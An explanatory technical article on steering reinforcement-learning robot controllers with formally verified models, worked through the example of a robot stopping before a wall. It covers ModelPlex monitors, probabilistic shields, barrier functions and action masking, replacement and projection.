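# Using a formally verified model to guide reinforcement learning in robotics

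## What does it mean for a verified model to guide a learning robot?

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a numerical score as feedback. Roboticists use it to produce controllers for walking, driving and handling objects, because good rules for these tasks are hard to write by hand. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a system, as represented in a model, meets a stated requirement. A learned controller may be very skilful without any guarantee that it meets such a requirement, and a proof alone does not produce a skilful controller. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have tried to combine the two methods by using a model with a proven safety property to steer the learning.

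Suppose a wheeled robot starts 1 m from a wall and drives straight towards it at 1 m/s. It should stop on a charging plate that covers the last 10 cm before the wall. The robot can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² and brake at up to 2 m/s², and its controller makes a new decision every 0.1 s.

### Learning by trial and error

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The state has to contain everything about the present that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's distance to the wall and its speed. Distance alone is not enough, because a robot 30 cm from the wall can stop easily at 0.2 m/s but only barely at 1 m/s. The action is an acceleration between −2 and +1 m/s². Because wheels slip and motors lag, the same action can lead to different next states, and the transition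 probabilities give the chance of each. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to events, such as +10 when the robot comes to rest on the plate, −100 when it hits the wall and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action.

Training aims at the highest expected discounted return. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, a tutorial on robots and virtual characters, defines the return as

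G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a late reward count for less than an early one. Take γ = 0.9. If the robot coasts for seven decisions and then brakes fully for five, it stops 5 cm from the wall, and its return is 10 × 0.9¹¹, or about 3.1. If it brakes at once to 0.2 m/s and creeps forward, it stops at the same spot after forty decisions and earns only 0.16. If it coasts for eight decisions before braking, it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s and its return is −35. The best of these three runs and the worst differ by a tenth of a second in when the braking starts.

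A common way to train the network is to adjust its weights by a policy gradient. The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, runs the robot through a whole episode, works out the return from each moment onwards, and then changes the weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the action a it took in state s. The gradient ∇ ln π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes this action more likely, and α is a small step size. The update therefore makes the action more likely after a positive return and less likely after a negative one.

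An example shows how slowly this works. The robot is 30 cm from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, and its policy chooses between full braking and coasting for one more decision. The policy has a single weight, passed through the usual logistic function, the odds start even, and α is 0.01. If the robot brakes, the return from that moment is 6.6 and the probability of braking there rises from 50% to 50.8%. If it coasts and brakes only afterwards, the return is −73 and the probability rises to 59%. The crash changes the policy about eleven times as much as the good stop does, yet the policy still coasts at that spot in four cases out of ten. The crashed episode also ended with the robot braking, so the same rule makes braking less likely at 20 cm, where it was the right choice. Only averaging over many episodes corrects this. Santana describes the estimates as noisy because each return depends on everything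 that happened up to the end of the episode.

So dangerous trials are part of the method. A policy learns that coasting at 30 cm is bad by doing it repeatedly. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that an ordinary learner explores randomly and executes undesired actions many times. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, write that it may take millions of unsafe actions. Roboticists therefore often train the policy in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and then copy the finished policy to the physical robot, a step called deployment.

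Training in simulation avoids damage from crashes, but neither simulation nor the penalty of −100 makes the finished policy safe. Suppose a riskier policy reaches the plate one decision sooner, which raises its return from 3.1 to 3.5, but occasionally hits the wall on a slippery floor. With the numbers above, it has the higher expected return as long as it crashes in fewer than about 0.9% of its runs, so an algorithm that maximises expected return should prefer it. A designer can raise the penalty, but any finite penalty still lets the algorithm trade crashes for time, at a rate the designer has to guess. Krasowski and colleagues call this kind of safety a soft constraint: the policy usually becomes safer with training, but without any formal guarantee. They distinguish it from probabilistic guarantees, which still allow occasional unsafe actions, and from hard guarantees, which hold both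 during and after training and require prior knowledge of how the system moves.

### What a proof establishes

That prior knowledge takes the form of a model, and formal verification starts from a model and a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. For the robot at the wall, the safety property might be that the distance to the wall never falls below zero. The wording of the property determines which collisions a proof rules out. For moving obstacles, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses a property that requires the distance to be positive whenever the robot is driving, so it still holds if a person walks into the robot while it stands still. That may be a sensible choice, since no controller can prevent every such collision, but anyone who relies on the proof needs to know that the property allows them.

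Testing checks only the cases tried, while a proof can cover every possible case. An engineer can simulate ten thousand approaches to the wall and find no collision, but distance and speed vary continuously, so infinitely many approaches remain untested. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between verification, which aims at a proof that covers every execution, and falsification, which systematically searches for an input that makes the system violate its specification. Falsification is good at finding faults, but failing to find one does not guarantee that the system has none.

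How can a finite proof cover infinitely many runs? If the model has finitely many states, a program can explore all of them, a technique called model checking. For continuous motion, one line of work uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that mix step-by-step decisions with differential equations. Hunt and colleagues write the claim to be proved as

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

The formula *init* describes the allowed starting states. The program *ctrl* describes the decisions the controller may take, and *plant* contains the differential equations for the motion until the next decision. The star means that decision and motion repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean that *safe* holds after every possible run. The proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, remains true after each round of decision and motion, and implies safety.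 In the wall example, a natural candidate is that the remaining distance is at least the braking distance. Once a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X has checked that one round preserves the condition, the result holds for any number of rounds.

The description of the controller in such a proof is deliberately loose. In Hunt and colleagues' example, the controller must brake when the robot is too close to a hazard and may do anything otherwise. The robot may use any acceleration it can produce when the wall is 1 m away, but it must brake firmly at 30 cm. The permitted actions are those that the proof shows keep the modelled robot safe.

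The proof does not rank the permitted actions. The robot that creeps to the plate in forty decisions takes only permitted actions, and so does the one that brakes late and arrives in twelve. A robot that stops at once and never moves again is also safe, but earns a return of zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) makes this point about a verified model of cruise control, in which one car follows another. The model allows a controller that always increases the gap to the car in front, which is safe but useless. The proof leaves open the problem of finding the best permitted actions, and learning is used to solve it. This division also makes the proof easier, because the verified controller can leave out goals such as a preferred cruising speed and deal only with collisions.

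### Where the proof can enter the training

A designer can use the proof at three points, the most direct of which is the choice of action. Either a component between the policy and the robot checks each action and replaces any that isn't permitted, or the policy chooses only from permitted actions. The robot would then never coast at 30 cm from the wall, even in the first episode, provided that it moves as the model predicts.

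The proof can also supply part of the reward. In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch (2023) turn conditions from a verified model into a number that measures how well an action respects them. They distinguish the state before the robot chooses an action, just after it chooses, and after it has moved. Because the model is predictive, the reward can respond to the choice before the robot moves. For example, it can penalize a decision to coast at 30 cm immediately, three decisions before the robot would reach the wall. This should help the robot learn faster, but the penalty alone doesn't prevent it from choosing to coast.

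The remaining option is to restrict the training to policies of a form that a verification tool can analyse. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method of this type that approximates a trained network by a short program, tries to verify the program, and refines it whenever the verifier finds a counterexample. The drawback is a narrower choice of policies. According to the survey, methods that search over programs have so far run only in fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, two-dimensional cars and simulated locomotion.

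### The model, the simulator, the robot and the policy

Discussions of "verified" learning often confuse four things. The verified model is a short mathematical description: distance changes according to speed, speed changes according to acceleration, the brakes slow the robot at 2 m/s², and the controller makes a decision every 0.1 s. The training simulator is a program that may include wheel slip, motor lag and sensor noise, which the verified model leaves out. The physical robot has worn tyres and drives on a real floor. The trained policy is a set of network weights that start out random and change during training, which usually takes place in the simulator.

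These four do not have to agree in every detail. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the verified model can be much simpler than the real system, as long as it over-approximates that system, meaning it allows everything the real system can do. For example, a model that fixes braking at exactly 2 m/s² does not cover a robot whose brakes manage only 1.9 m/s², which needs 1.3 cm more than the model predicts to stop from 1 m/s. A model that allows any value between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s² covers this robot, but it also rules out a few actions that would have been safe on it.

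Fulton and Platzer call a model accurate for an environment if, whenever the robot takes a permitted action, the environment responds in one of the ways the model allows. Their safety theorem for learning assumes an accurate model. Hunt and colleagues, whose system gets its information from images, also assume that the object detector locates every relevant object to within a known error, that the robot starts in a safe state, and that every state it reaches by safe actions offers at least one further safe action. They consider such assumptions mild for most practical systems. That seems fair for the starting state, which an engineer can check, but the assumption about the detector is harder to accept when the robot works in a building that nobody has photographed.

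Of the four, the proof described here is about the verified model, and the trained policy does not appear in it. *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (Mitsch, 2024) explains that including a full neural network in the model typically makes a proof over unlimited time infeasible, so the model contains a description of acceptable decisions instead. Examining the network alone would not establish safety either, because whether "coast" is a safe output depends on the brakes and the distance to the wall. The proof applies to the policy only if someone shows that the policy's decisions stay within that description or adds a component that forces them to. Applying it to the robot requires measuring the robot's brakes.

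## How does a proof about a model become a set of permitted actions?

The robot approaching the wall must choose an acceleration ten times a second. A proof about its model can help with that choice only after someone turns the proof into a test that each action passes or fails. For this robot, the test compares the distance left to the wall with the distance the robot would need to stop if it took the proposed action for one control period and then braked as hard as it could.

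### The stopping distance

A robot that moves at speed v and brakes at rate B stops after v/B seconds and v²/2B metres. At 1 m/s and 2 m/s² this makes 0.25 m. But 0.25 m of free floor is enough only if the robot brakes now, because any other action runs for a whole control period before the controller can correct it. Suppose the robot accelerates at A = 1 m/s² for the period ε = 0.1 s. It covers vε + Aε²/2 = 0.105 m and then moves at 1.1 m/s, from which braking takes another 1.1²/4 = 0.3025 m. In all it needs 0.4075 m. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* gives the same sum for arbitrary values:

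v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)

The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The rest is the distance covered during the control period plus the extra braking distance that the higher speed causes. For coasting, A = 0 and the formula reduces to v²/2B + vε, or 0.35 m.

At 0.38 m from the wall, the robot may therefore brake or coast, but it may not accelerate at 1 m/s². It may accelerate more gently. If we replace A with an arbitrary acceleration a, the robot needs exactly 0.38 m when a is about 0.53 m/s², so every lower value is permitted. At 0.30 m, the limit drops to −0.95 m/s², so the robot has to use nearly half of its braking power.

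The robot in that paper drives along curves on an open floor, so the proof had to show that a distance calculated for a straight line is also enough on every circular arc. To keep the arithmetic manageable, the paper measures distance as the larger of the two coordinate differences. For an obstacle diagonally ahead, the required distance can be up to √2 times the true stopping distance, 0.58 m instead of 0.41 m in the example. This is still safe, but it forbids some harmless actions.

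### Why checking one round is enough

Under the complete rule, the robot may always brake, but it may coast or accelerate only if its distance to the wall is at least the length given by the formula. The remaining step is to prove that a robot following this rule never hits the wall, however many decisions it makes.

The proof needs a stronger loop invariant than "the distance d to the wall is not negative", because that condition can hold before a round and fail after it. For example, a robot 10 cm from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s will hit it within two control periods whatever it does. The candidate mentioned earlier, that a full stop is still possible, is strong enough. In symbols, it is d ≥ v²/2B.

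The condition holds at the start because the robot has 1 m of floor and needs 0.25 m to stop. It also implies safety, because v²/2B is never negative, so d cannot be negative either.

The proof shows that a round preserves the condition by checking each kind of action. If the robot brakes for t seconds, it travels vt − Bt²/2 metres. Its braking distance falls from v²/2B to (v − Bt)²/2B, which is a drop of the same amount, so both sides of the inequality shrink equally and the spare distance stays constant. For example, a robot that starts braking 0.30 m from the wall with 5 cm to spare stops 5 cm from the wall. If the robot coasts or accelerates, the test has already checked that d covers the distance travelled in the period plus the braking distance afterwards, so the robot can still stop in time when the period ends. If the controller decides earlier, the robot has travelled less far and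 gained less speed, so the condition holds with more room to spare. The proof therefore needs only an upper limit on the control period.

Since each round preserves the condition, the robot stays safe however long it runs. The proof also leaves v, A, B and ε as variables, so it applies to every robot of this kind once that robot's values are substituted.

The states with d ≥ v²/2B form a controlled-invariant set, meaning that from any state in the set, some choice of actions keeps the robot there forever. An action is permitted if it keeps the robot in the set. Methods for finding such a set differ in what they guarantee and in how large a model they can handle.

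### Differential dynamic logic and ModelPlex

With a theorem prover, a person writes the model as a short program. For the wall, *ctrl* and *plant* in the formula init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe could read:

- ctrl: (a := −B) ∪ (?d ≥ v²/2B + vε; a := 0) ∪ (?d ≥ v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε); a := A)
- plant: t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

The symbol := assigns a value, and ∪ lets the controller take either alternative. A question mark introduces a test, and the model discards any run that fails it. The primes in the second line mark rates of change. The conditions after & hold throughout the motion. They ensure that braking never pushes the robot backwards and that the controller decides again within ε seconds. Logicians call this notation a hybrid program because it mixes computer steps with continuous motion.

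KeYmaera X applies axioms that split such a program into smaller pieces until only statements about real numbers remain. When the equations of motion have no convenient solution, as for a robot moving along a curve, the proof can instead use facts about how quantities change, such as that the robot cannot leave a square around its last position. The person usually has to find the loop invariant and the tests, but Mitsch describes newer techniques that automate part of this work. They start from an incomplete program, such as a list of actions without the conditions under which each is safe, and compute the missing conditions.

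The guarantee is the strongest of any method here because it covers unlimited time and all parameter values at once. The number of states is not an obstacle, because the prover never lists them, but the arithmetic is. Mitsch and Platzer note in *ModelPlex* (2016) that the computation needed to decide whether a formula about real numbers is always true grows doubly exponentially, so each extra variable in the model can add a great deal of work. Verified models therefore tend to be short.

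ModelPlex turns the finished proof into something a robot can evaluate. It starts from the claim that at least one run of the model leads from the state before to the state after. The prover tries to prove this claim in advance but cannot finish, because the measured values are still unknown. The monitor consists of the arithmetic conditions on the two states that remain unproved. The robot completes the proof for its current run by putting the values it measures into these conditions.

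For the wall, the controller monitor comes down to one line. An action a passes if

a = −2, or a = 0 and d ≥ v²/4 + 0.1v, or a = 1 and d ≥ v²/4 + 0.15v + 0.0075

At 0.38 m and 1 m/s, the first two alternatives are true and the last is false. Fulton and Platzer treat such a monitor as a function of state and action, and the permitted actions are those for which it returns "true". This set is never empty here because the monitor allows braking unconditionally. Evaluating the formula takes a handful of multiplications. In general, the effort grows only in proportion to the formula's length, because the proof is done beforehand. To account for rounding, Mitsch and Platzer's monitor replaces every number with a small interval that contains it and accepts an action only if the whole interval passes.

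Mitsch and Platzer reject monitoring the safety property or the invariant directly, because either check would come too late. If a robot coasts when it is 0.30 m from the wall, one period later it is 0.20 m away but needs 0.25 m to stop. A check of the distance would raise no alarm yet, because the distance is still positive. A check of the invariant would raise one, but the robot could no longer stop before the wall. The controller monitor rejects the decision to coast before the command reaches the motors.

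ModelPlex also produces a model monitor, which compares the robot's measured motion with the motion the equations allow. A robot that coasts from 0.38 m at 1 m/s should be at 0.28 m a tenth of a second later. If the sensor reads 0.26 m, the model cannot account for the reading, so the proof no longer applies and a fallback controller takes over. Mitsch and Platzer prove that as long as the model monitor holds from each measurement to the next, the current state satisfies the safety property. But the monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, when the robot may already be in danger. They therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before the robot moves whether an action would remain safe under any deviation up to a stated size. With an exact model, even a millimetre of sensor noise would violate the model monitor, so in practice the model has to include the expected errors.

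### Games against the environment

When a model has finitely many states, a program can find the controlled-invariant set without a person supplying an invariant. It treats the task as a game in which the robot picks an action, the environment picks any response the model allows, and the robot loses if it ever enters a forbidden state. The winning region is the set of states from which the robot can avoid forbidden states forever, whatever the environment does. This calculation is a form of reactive synthesis, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as generating programs that continually receive inputs from their environment and meet their specification by construction. A safety filter computed this way is called a shield.

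The wall gives a small example, with distance divided into steps of 1 cm and speed into steps of 0.2 m/s, which is what full braking removes in one period. To keep the game short, the robot can only brake or coast. When it brakes from 1 m/s, it moves 9, 7, 5, 3 and then 1 cm in successive periods. When it coasts at 1 m/s, it moves 10 cm per period. In any period in which the robot moves, the environment chooses whether it slides 1 cm further.

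The program begins with all states in which the distance is not negative. It then deletes every state in which no action is certain to lead to a state that is still on the list, and repeats this until nothing changes. At 1 m/s the calculation goes as follows:

- The first pass deletes all distances below 10 cm, because even a braking robot may travel 9 + 1 cm.
- The second pass deletes those below 18 cm. Braking from 17 cm, for instance, may leave the robot 7 cm from the wall at 0.8 m/s, and the first pass has already deleted that state.
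- Three more passes raise the limit to 24, 28 and finally 30 cm.
- The sixth pass deletes nothing, and the program stops.

At 1 m/s the winning region therefore begins at 30 cm, which allows 25 cm for braking and 5 cm for five possible slides. An action is permitted if the robot stays inside the region whether or not it slides. Coasting from 38 cm could leave it at 27 cm, still at full speed, which is outside the region, so the shield forbids it. Coasting is permitted from 41 cm. Without slides, the same procedure gives 25 cm for the region and 35 cm for coasting, which match the formula exactly.

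Like the theorem prover's result, this one holds for any length of time, because a robot that takes only permitted actions never leaves the region. It also holds for the worst possible sequence of slides. The numbers in this example fall on whole centimetres, but usually one grid cell stands for many real positions and speeds. The model then has to include every cell the robot could reach from any of them, which keeps the shield safe but makes it more cautious.

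Games can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as "after a bump, stay below 0.4 m/s until someone presses reset". Designers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. A program translates the rule into a small automaton that tracks what has happened so far, and the game's states become all the combinations of robot state and automaton state.

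The main difficulty is the number of these combinations. The wall example has 606 states, but a robot in a 10 m by 10 m room has 432 million if the model records its position to the nearest centimetre, its heading in steps of 5° and the same six speeds. Adding one person's position to the nearest centimetre multiplies that number by a million.

### Risk from probabilistic model checking

A game treats a slide that happens once in a million periods exactly like one that happens every time. If the designer knows how likely each response is, the model becomes an MDP, and a probabilistic model checker can compute how likely each action is to end in an accident. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action a in a state s by a sum over the possible next states s′:

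risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and p(s′) is the probability of an accident from s′ onward under the safest possible policy. The risk of an action is therefore the probability of an accident if the robot takes that action once and then behaves as safely as it can. The designer sets a threshold, and the shield permits the actions whose risk does not exceed it.

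Suppose that in the wall game the robot has a 10% chance of sliding in each moving period, independently of the others. A robot that coasts at 38 cm and then brakes for five periods needs 35 cm, which leaves 3 cm. It hits the wall if it slides in at least four of the six periods, which has a probability of 0.13%. A threshold of 1% therefore permits coasting at 38 cm. With a threshold of 0.1%, the robot may coast only at 39 cm or more, and with a threshold of zero, only at 41 cm or more, the same answer as in the game.

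The extra freedom depends on the probabilities being right. If a slide actually happens in 20% of periods, the risk of coasting at 38 cm is 1.7%, which is about thirteen times as high and exceeds the looser threshold.

The threshold applies to each action, not to the training as a whole, so its protection is easy to overestimate. The formula assumes that the robot behaves as safely as possible after the action, but a learner can go on to take more slightly risky actions. Even with only one such decision per run, a robot that coasts at 38 cm in each of a thousand approaches has a 72% chance of hitting the wall at least once. A robot may also reach a state where no action meets the threshold. The shield of Pranger and Könighofer then permits the least risky actions, which is sensible but no longer meets the designer's requirement.

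Their shield-building program, Tempest, extends the model checker Storm, and as of 2026 they know of no other available tool that builds shields for probabilistic environments. Until recently, users had to load Tempest's table of actions into their training program by hand. A new Python library, tempestpy, now connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. The user supplies a property, a threshold and a model written in the modelling language PRISM. The library computes all the risks once, before training, and then applies the shield at every step. One example in their paper uses a threshold of 5% and counts only accidents within the next 15 steps, which would be 1.5 s at ten decisions a second. The property can also cover an unlimited number of steps, as it does in the paper's experiments.

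The new version also handles stochastic games, which combine chance with opponents. A model can then include probabilities for slides and the assumption that a person in the room behaves as badly as possible. For these games, Pranger and Könighofer added calculations whose results provably hold against the opponents' worst behaviour. Tempest had previously offered such calculations only for MDPs.

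Tempest is still at an early stage for robotics. Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically only for their own collection of grid worlds, and they call building a faithful model a formidable challenge. Tempest also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to address both limits with a more compact representation of states and automatic translation for libraries such as the robot simulator Isaac Lab. They also cite work by other researchers that extends shields to hybrid systems and to specifications over infinite or continuous domains.

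### Reachable sets and barrier functions

Another method computes reachable sets, which works directly with continuous states and needs no general proof for all parameter values. A reachable set contains every state the modelled robot can be in at a given time, for any starting state and disturbances the model allows. Tools can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute a somewhat larger set that encloses it and has a simple shape, such as a box. If the larger set contains no collision, neither does the exact one.

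Suppose the sensors measure a distance to the wall of 0.38 m to within 1 cm and a speed of 1 m/s to within 0.02 m/s, and the brakes slow the robot at between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s². If the robot coasts for one period, its distance afterwards is between 0.268 and 0.292 m and its speed is between 0.98 and 1.02 m/s. In the worst case, it then needs 0.289 m to stop but has only 0.268 m, so coasting is not permitted. If it brakes at once, it stops at least 8 cm from the wall.

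The box after coasting also contains combinations that cannot occur, such as 0.268 m together with 0.98 m/s, because the slowest robot cannot have travelled furthest. Each further step adds more of these combinations, until the set is too large to be useful. Mitsch puts the practical limit for tools that analyse a neural network together with its surroundings at a few seconds at most, which is far too short for a flight of several hours. A ground robot can often avoid this problem because, unlike an aircraft in flight, it can stop in front of a wall and be safe for as long as it stays there. Each calculation then has to cover only one action followed by a full stop, which takes about 0.7 s.

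The remaining method replaces the calculation of sets by an inequality. A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. In every state of the safe set there must also be an available action for which

dh/dt ≥ −c · h

Here c is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but only slowly as h approaches zero, and not at all when h is zero. A robot that always satisfies the condition keeps h at or above h₀e^(−ct), where h₀ is its value at the start, so h never becomes negative.

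For the wall, h can be the spare distance d − v²/(2B), which is the loop invariant in another form. While the robot moves, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/B). This rate is zero under full braking, so a suitable action always exists. At 0.38 m and 1 m/s, h is 0.13 m. With c = 10 per second, the condition permits any acceleration up to 0.6 m/s². With c = 5, the robot must already brake at 0.7 m/s² or more. A smaller c makes the robot brake earlier and more gently.

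The inequality permits 0.6 m/s², but the stopping-distance formula allowed only 0.53 m/s² in the same state. A robot that holds 0.6 m/s² for a whole control period needs 0.384 m to stop and has only 0.38 m. The inequality guarantees safety if the robot can adjust its acceleration at every instant, but this robot decides ten times a second. The designer therefore has to add a margin or require h to be large enough at the end of the period. Requiring only that h not be negative at that point permits the same actions as the formula.

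Checking the inequality takes little computation even for a robot with many joints, so barrier functions are useful where a grid would be impractical. Finding h is hard because a function that looks reasonable may have states in which no acceleration within the robot's limits satisfies the condition. Some researchers train a neural network to represent h, an approach that Manganaris and colleagues mention under the name "certificate functions". Unless someone then proves that the trained network meets the two conditions, the set it defines may not be controlled-invariant.

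### What still has to be trusted

The designer chooses which property to prove, and that choice affects which actions are permitted. If the obstacle is a person who may walk towards the robot at up to 1 m/s, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* adds the distance that the person can cover before the robot has stopped. The robot may then accelerate only if it has 1.06 m of free space, instead of 0.41 m. This guarantees only that the robot is standing still when they touch. A stricter property in the same paper also leaves the person room to stop, which raises the requirement to 1.81 m for someone who reacts within half a second and slows down at 2 m/s². The designer makes the same choice less visibly when marking states as unsafe in a game or an MDP, or when defining h for a barrier function.

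Every method's guarantee also depends on its model being correct. For a theorem prover or a barrier function, the equations and constants such as B must be right. For a game, the list of things the environment can do must be complete. If the robot can slide 2 cm on the floor, the shield computed above is wrong. For an MDP, the probabilities must be right as well. ModelPlex derives a check on the model from the proof itself, but designers who use the other methods have to add one separately.

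The guarantee also depends on the software that does the calculation. Mitsch objects to reachability tools partly because so much of their code has to be correct for the result to hold. Users of theorem provers have tried to reduce the amount of code that must be trusted. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) verified KeYmaera X with a second prover, Isabelle/HOL, and carried the proof down to the executable controller, so that safety depends only on whether the physical surroundings behave as modelled. A related project, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, built a verified program that rechecks proofs exported from KeYmaera X, so that a mistake in the prover would be caught. A shield from a model checker usually relies on an algorithm proved correct on paper and an implementation that users have to trust.

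Finally, the permitted actions depend on the measured state, so a robot that measures 0.38 m when the true distance is 0.34 m will coast when it should brake. If the measurement error has a known limit, the model can include it, and the robot must then act as if the true distance were the shortest one consistent with the reading. At a reading of 0.38 m, it may still coast if the error is at most 2 cm, but not if the error can reach 4 cm.

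A finite-state shield also needs a function that converts readings into states of the model. In tempestpy, the user writes this function by hand. Rounding to the nearest value can break the guarantee. In the game without slides, coasting is permitted from 35 cm, so a robot at 34.6 cm may coast if the function rounds its distance to 35 cm. After coasting, it is 24.6 cm from the wall but needs 25 cm to stop. The function therefore has to round distances down and round speeds up.

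## How can the permitted actions restrict what the robot tries?

When the robot is 0.38 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, the stopping-distance test permits braking and coasting but not accelerating. A designer can enforce this in several ways. Masking removes accelerating from the policy's options before it chooses. Replacement lets the policy propose accelerating but executes a permitted action instead. Projection changes the proposed acceleration to the nearest permitted value. The modelled robot is equally safe in each case, because only permitted actions reach the motors. The methods differ in which actions the robot tries and in how each trial changes the policy.

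### Masking

Suppose the policy network gives accelerating a score of 2, coasting 1 and braking 0. The usual softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A mask leaves accelerating out of the total, so the probabilities become 0.73 for coasting and 0.27 for braking. The policy still prefers coasting by the same factor of 2.7. Krasowski and colleagues write the masked policy as

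π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) · π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s)

Here φ(s, a) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for any other, and the sum runs over the permitted actions a′.

The learner records the action the robot executed, which is also the one the policy chose. But the learner must compute the gradient from π_m, not π. Suppose the robot coasts at 0.38 m and comes to rest on the plate with its sixth decision, for a return of 5.9. With the earlier step size of 0.01, the correct update raises the score for coasting by 0.016, lowers the score for braking by the same amount and leaves the score for accelerating at 2. An update based on π would lower the score for accelerating by 0.039, although the robot never tried it. Because the network uses the same weights for similar states, the robot might then accelerate less often at 0.45 m, where accelerating is permitted.

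Some algorithms learn values instead of probabilities. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return that follows each action in each state, called its Q-value, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Under a mask, the maximum has to run only over the actions permitted in s′. Suppose the robot coasts from 0.48 m to 0.38 m, where the untrained network happens to value accelerating at 9 and coasting, the better permitted action, at 5. With γ = 0.9, an unrestricted maximum would set the target for coasting at 0.48 m to 8.1 instead of 4.5. The robot never accelerates at 0.38 m, so no trial there would correct the 9.

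Masking requires the full list of permitted actions before every choice. This is trivial with three accelerations, but an arm with seven motors and eleven settings per motor has 19.5 million possible actions to check. The learning algorithm must also accept a mask, so the library by Pranger and Könighofer offers masking, which they call a pre-shield, only for algorithms that do.

### Replacement and the learner's record

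A filter that replaces actions checks only the action the policy proposes. If that action is permitted, the robot executes it. Otherwise, a fallback controller supplies another. The learning algorithm can stay the same because the filter is part of its environment. In the library, this kind of filter is called a post-shield, and the user chooses the substitute, which can be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the permitted action with the highest Q-value.

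The choice of substitute has a large effect on what the robot tries. With the scores 2, 1 and 0, the robot at 0.38 m behaves as follows:

| Treatment of accelerating | Robot coasts | Robot brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 73% | 27% |
| Replacement by braking | 24% | 76% |
| Replacement by a random permitted action | 58% | 42% |
| Moving it to the nearest permitted action, coasting | 91% | 9% |

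When braking is the substitute action, the robot brakes on three visits out of four, although the policy chooses braking only 9% of the time. A random substitute spreads the trials more evenly. Krasowski and colleagues note that this encourages exploration but makes less use of what the policy has already learned.

The designer has to decide whether, after a replacement, the learner records the action the policy proposed or the one the robot executed. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating, the filter brakes instead, and the robot still reaches the plate for a return of 5.9. If the learner records the proposal, the update raises the probability of proposing acceleration from 66.5% to 67.2%. This is consistent, though it looks like a mistake, because at 0.38 m the filter makes "accelerate" a second command for braking. Coasting and braking can also earn 5.9 from here, so over many visits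 the updates cancel out. The policy never learns to stop proposing the forbidden action, because proposing it doesn't lower the return.

A penalty for each correction discourages the robot from proposing actions that aren't permitted. If the penalty is 1, proposing to accelerate earns 4.9 while the permitted actions earn 5.9, so the policy gradually shifts towards the permitted actions.

The learner can instead record the executed action. The record is then accurate, but the policy gradient assumes that the recorded actions are a sample of the policy's own choices. The policy chooses braking on 9% of visits, but braking makes up 76% of the record. With the simple REINFORCE rule, the average update therefore raises the score for braking and lowers the score for accelerating, and it would do so even if braking earned 5 and coasting 5.9. As a result, the policy drifts towards copying the fallback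 controller. More advanced algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) compare each return with an expected value, which removes much of this drift. But PPO is on-policy, meaning that it assumes its data come from the current policy, and the executed actions don't. DQN is off-policy and can learn from actions that another controller chose, because the value of braking at 0.38 m doesn't depend on which controller chose it.

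Krasowski and colleagues also test a fourth option. After every correction, it stores one record of the proposed action with its penalty and another of the executed action without a penalty.

### Projection

If the robot can choose any acceleration between −2 and 1 m/s², the filter can stay closer to the policy's proposal. Projection selects the permitted action closest to the proposal. A proposal of 1 m/s² becomes about 0.53 m/s², the largest value that still allows the robot to stop, and a proposal of 0.4 m/s² passes unchanged.

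With a control barrier function, a formula gives the result directly. Suppose the state changes at the rate m(s) + b(s)·a, where m describes the motion without any action and b the effect of the action. The barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −c·h then has the form q + p·a ≥ 0, with

q = ∇h · m + c·h and p = ∇h · b

The nearest action to a proposal a₀ that meets this condition is

a = a₀ + max(0, −(q + p·a₀)) · p / |p|²

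For the wall, h is d − v²/4. When the robot is 0.38 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, with c = 10 per second, q is 0.3 and p is −0.5. A proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² misses the condition by 0.2, so the formula changes it by 0.2 × (−0.5) / 0.25 = −0.4 and returns 0.6 m/s². Because the robot chooses an acceleration only every 0.1 s, the designer still has to lower this limit to 0.53 m/s².

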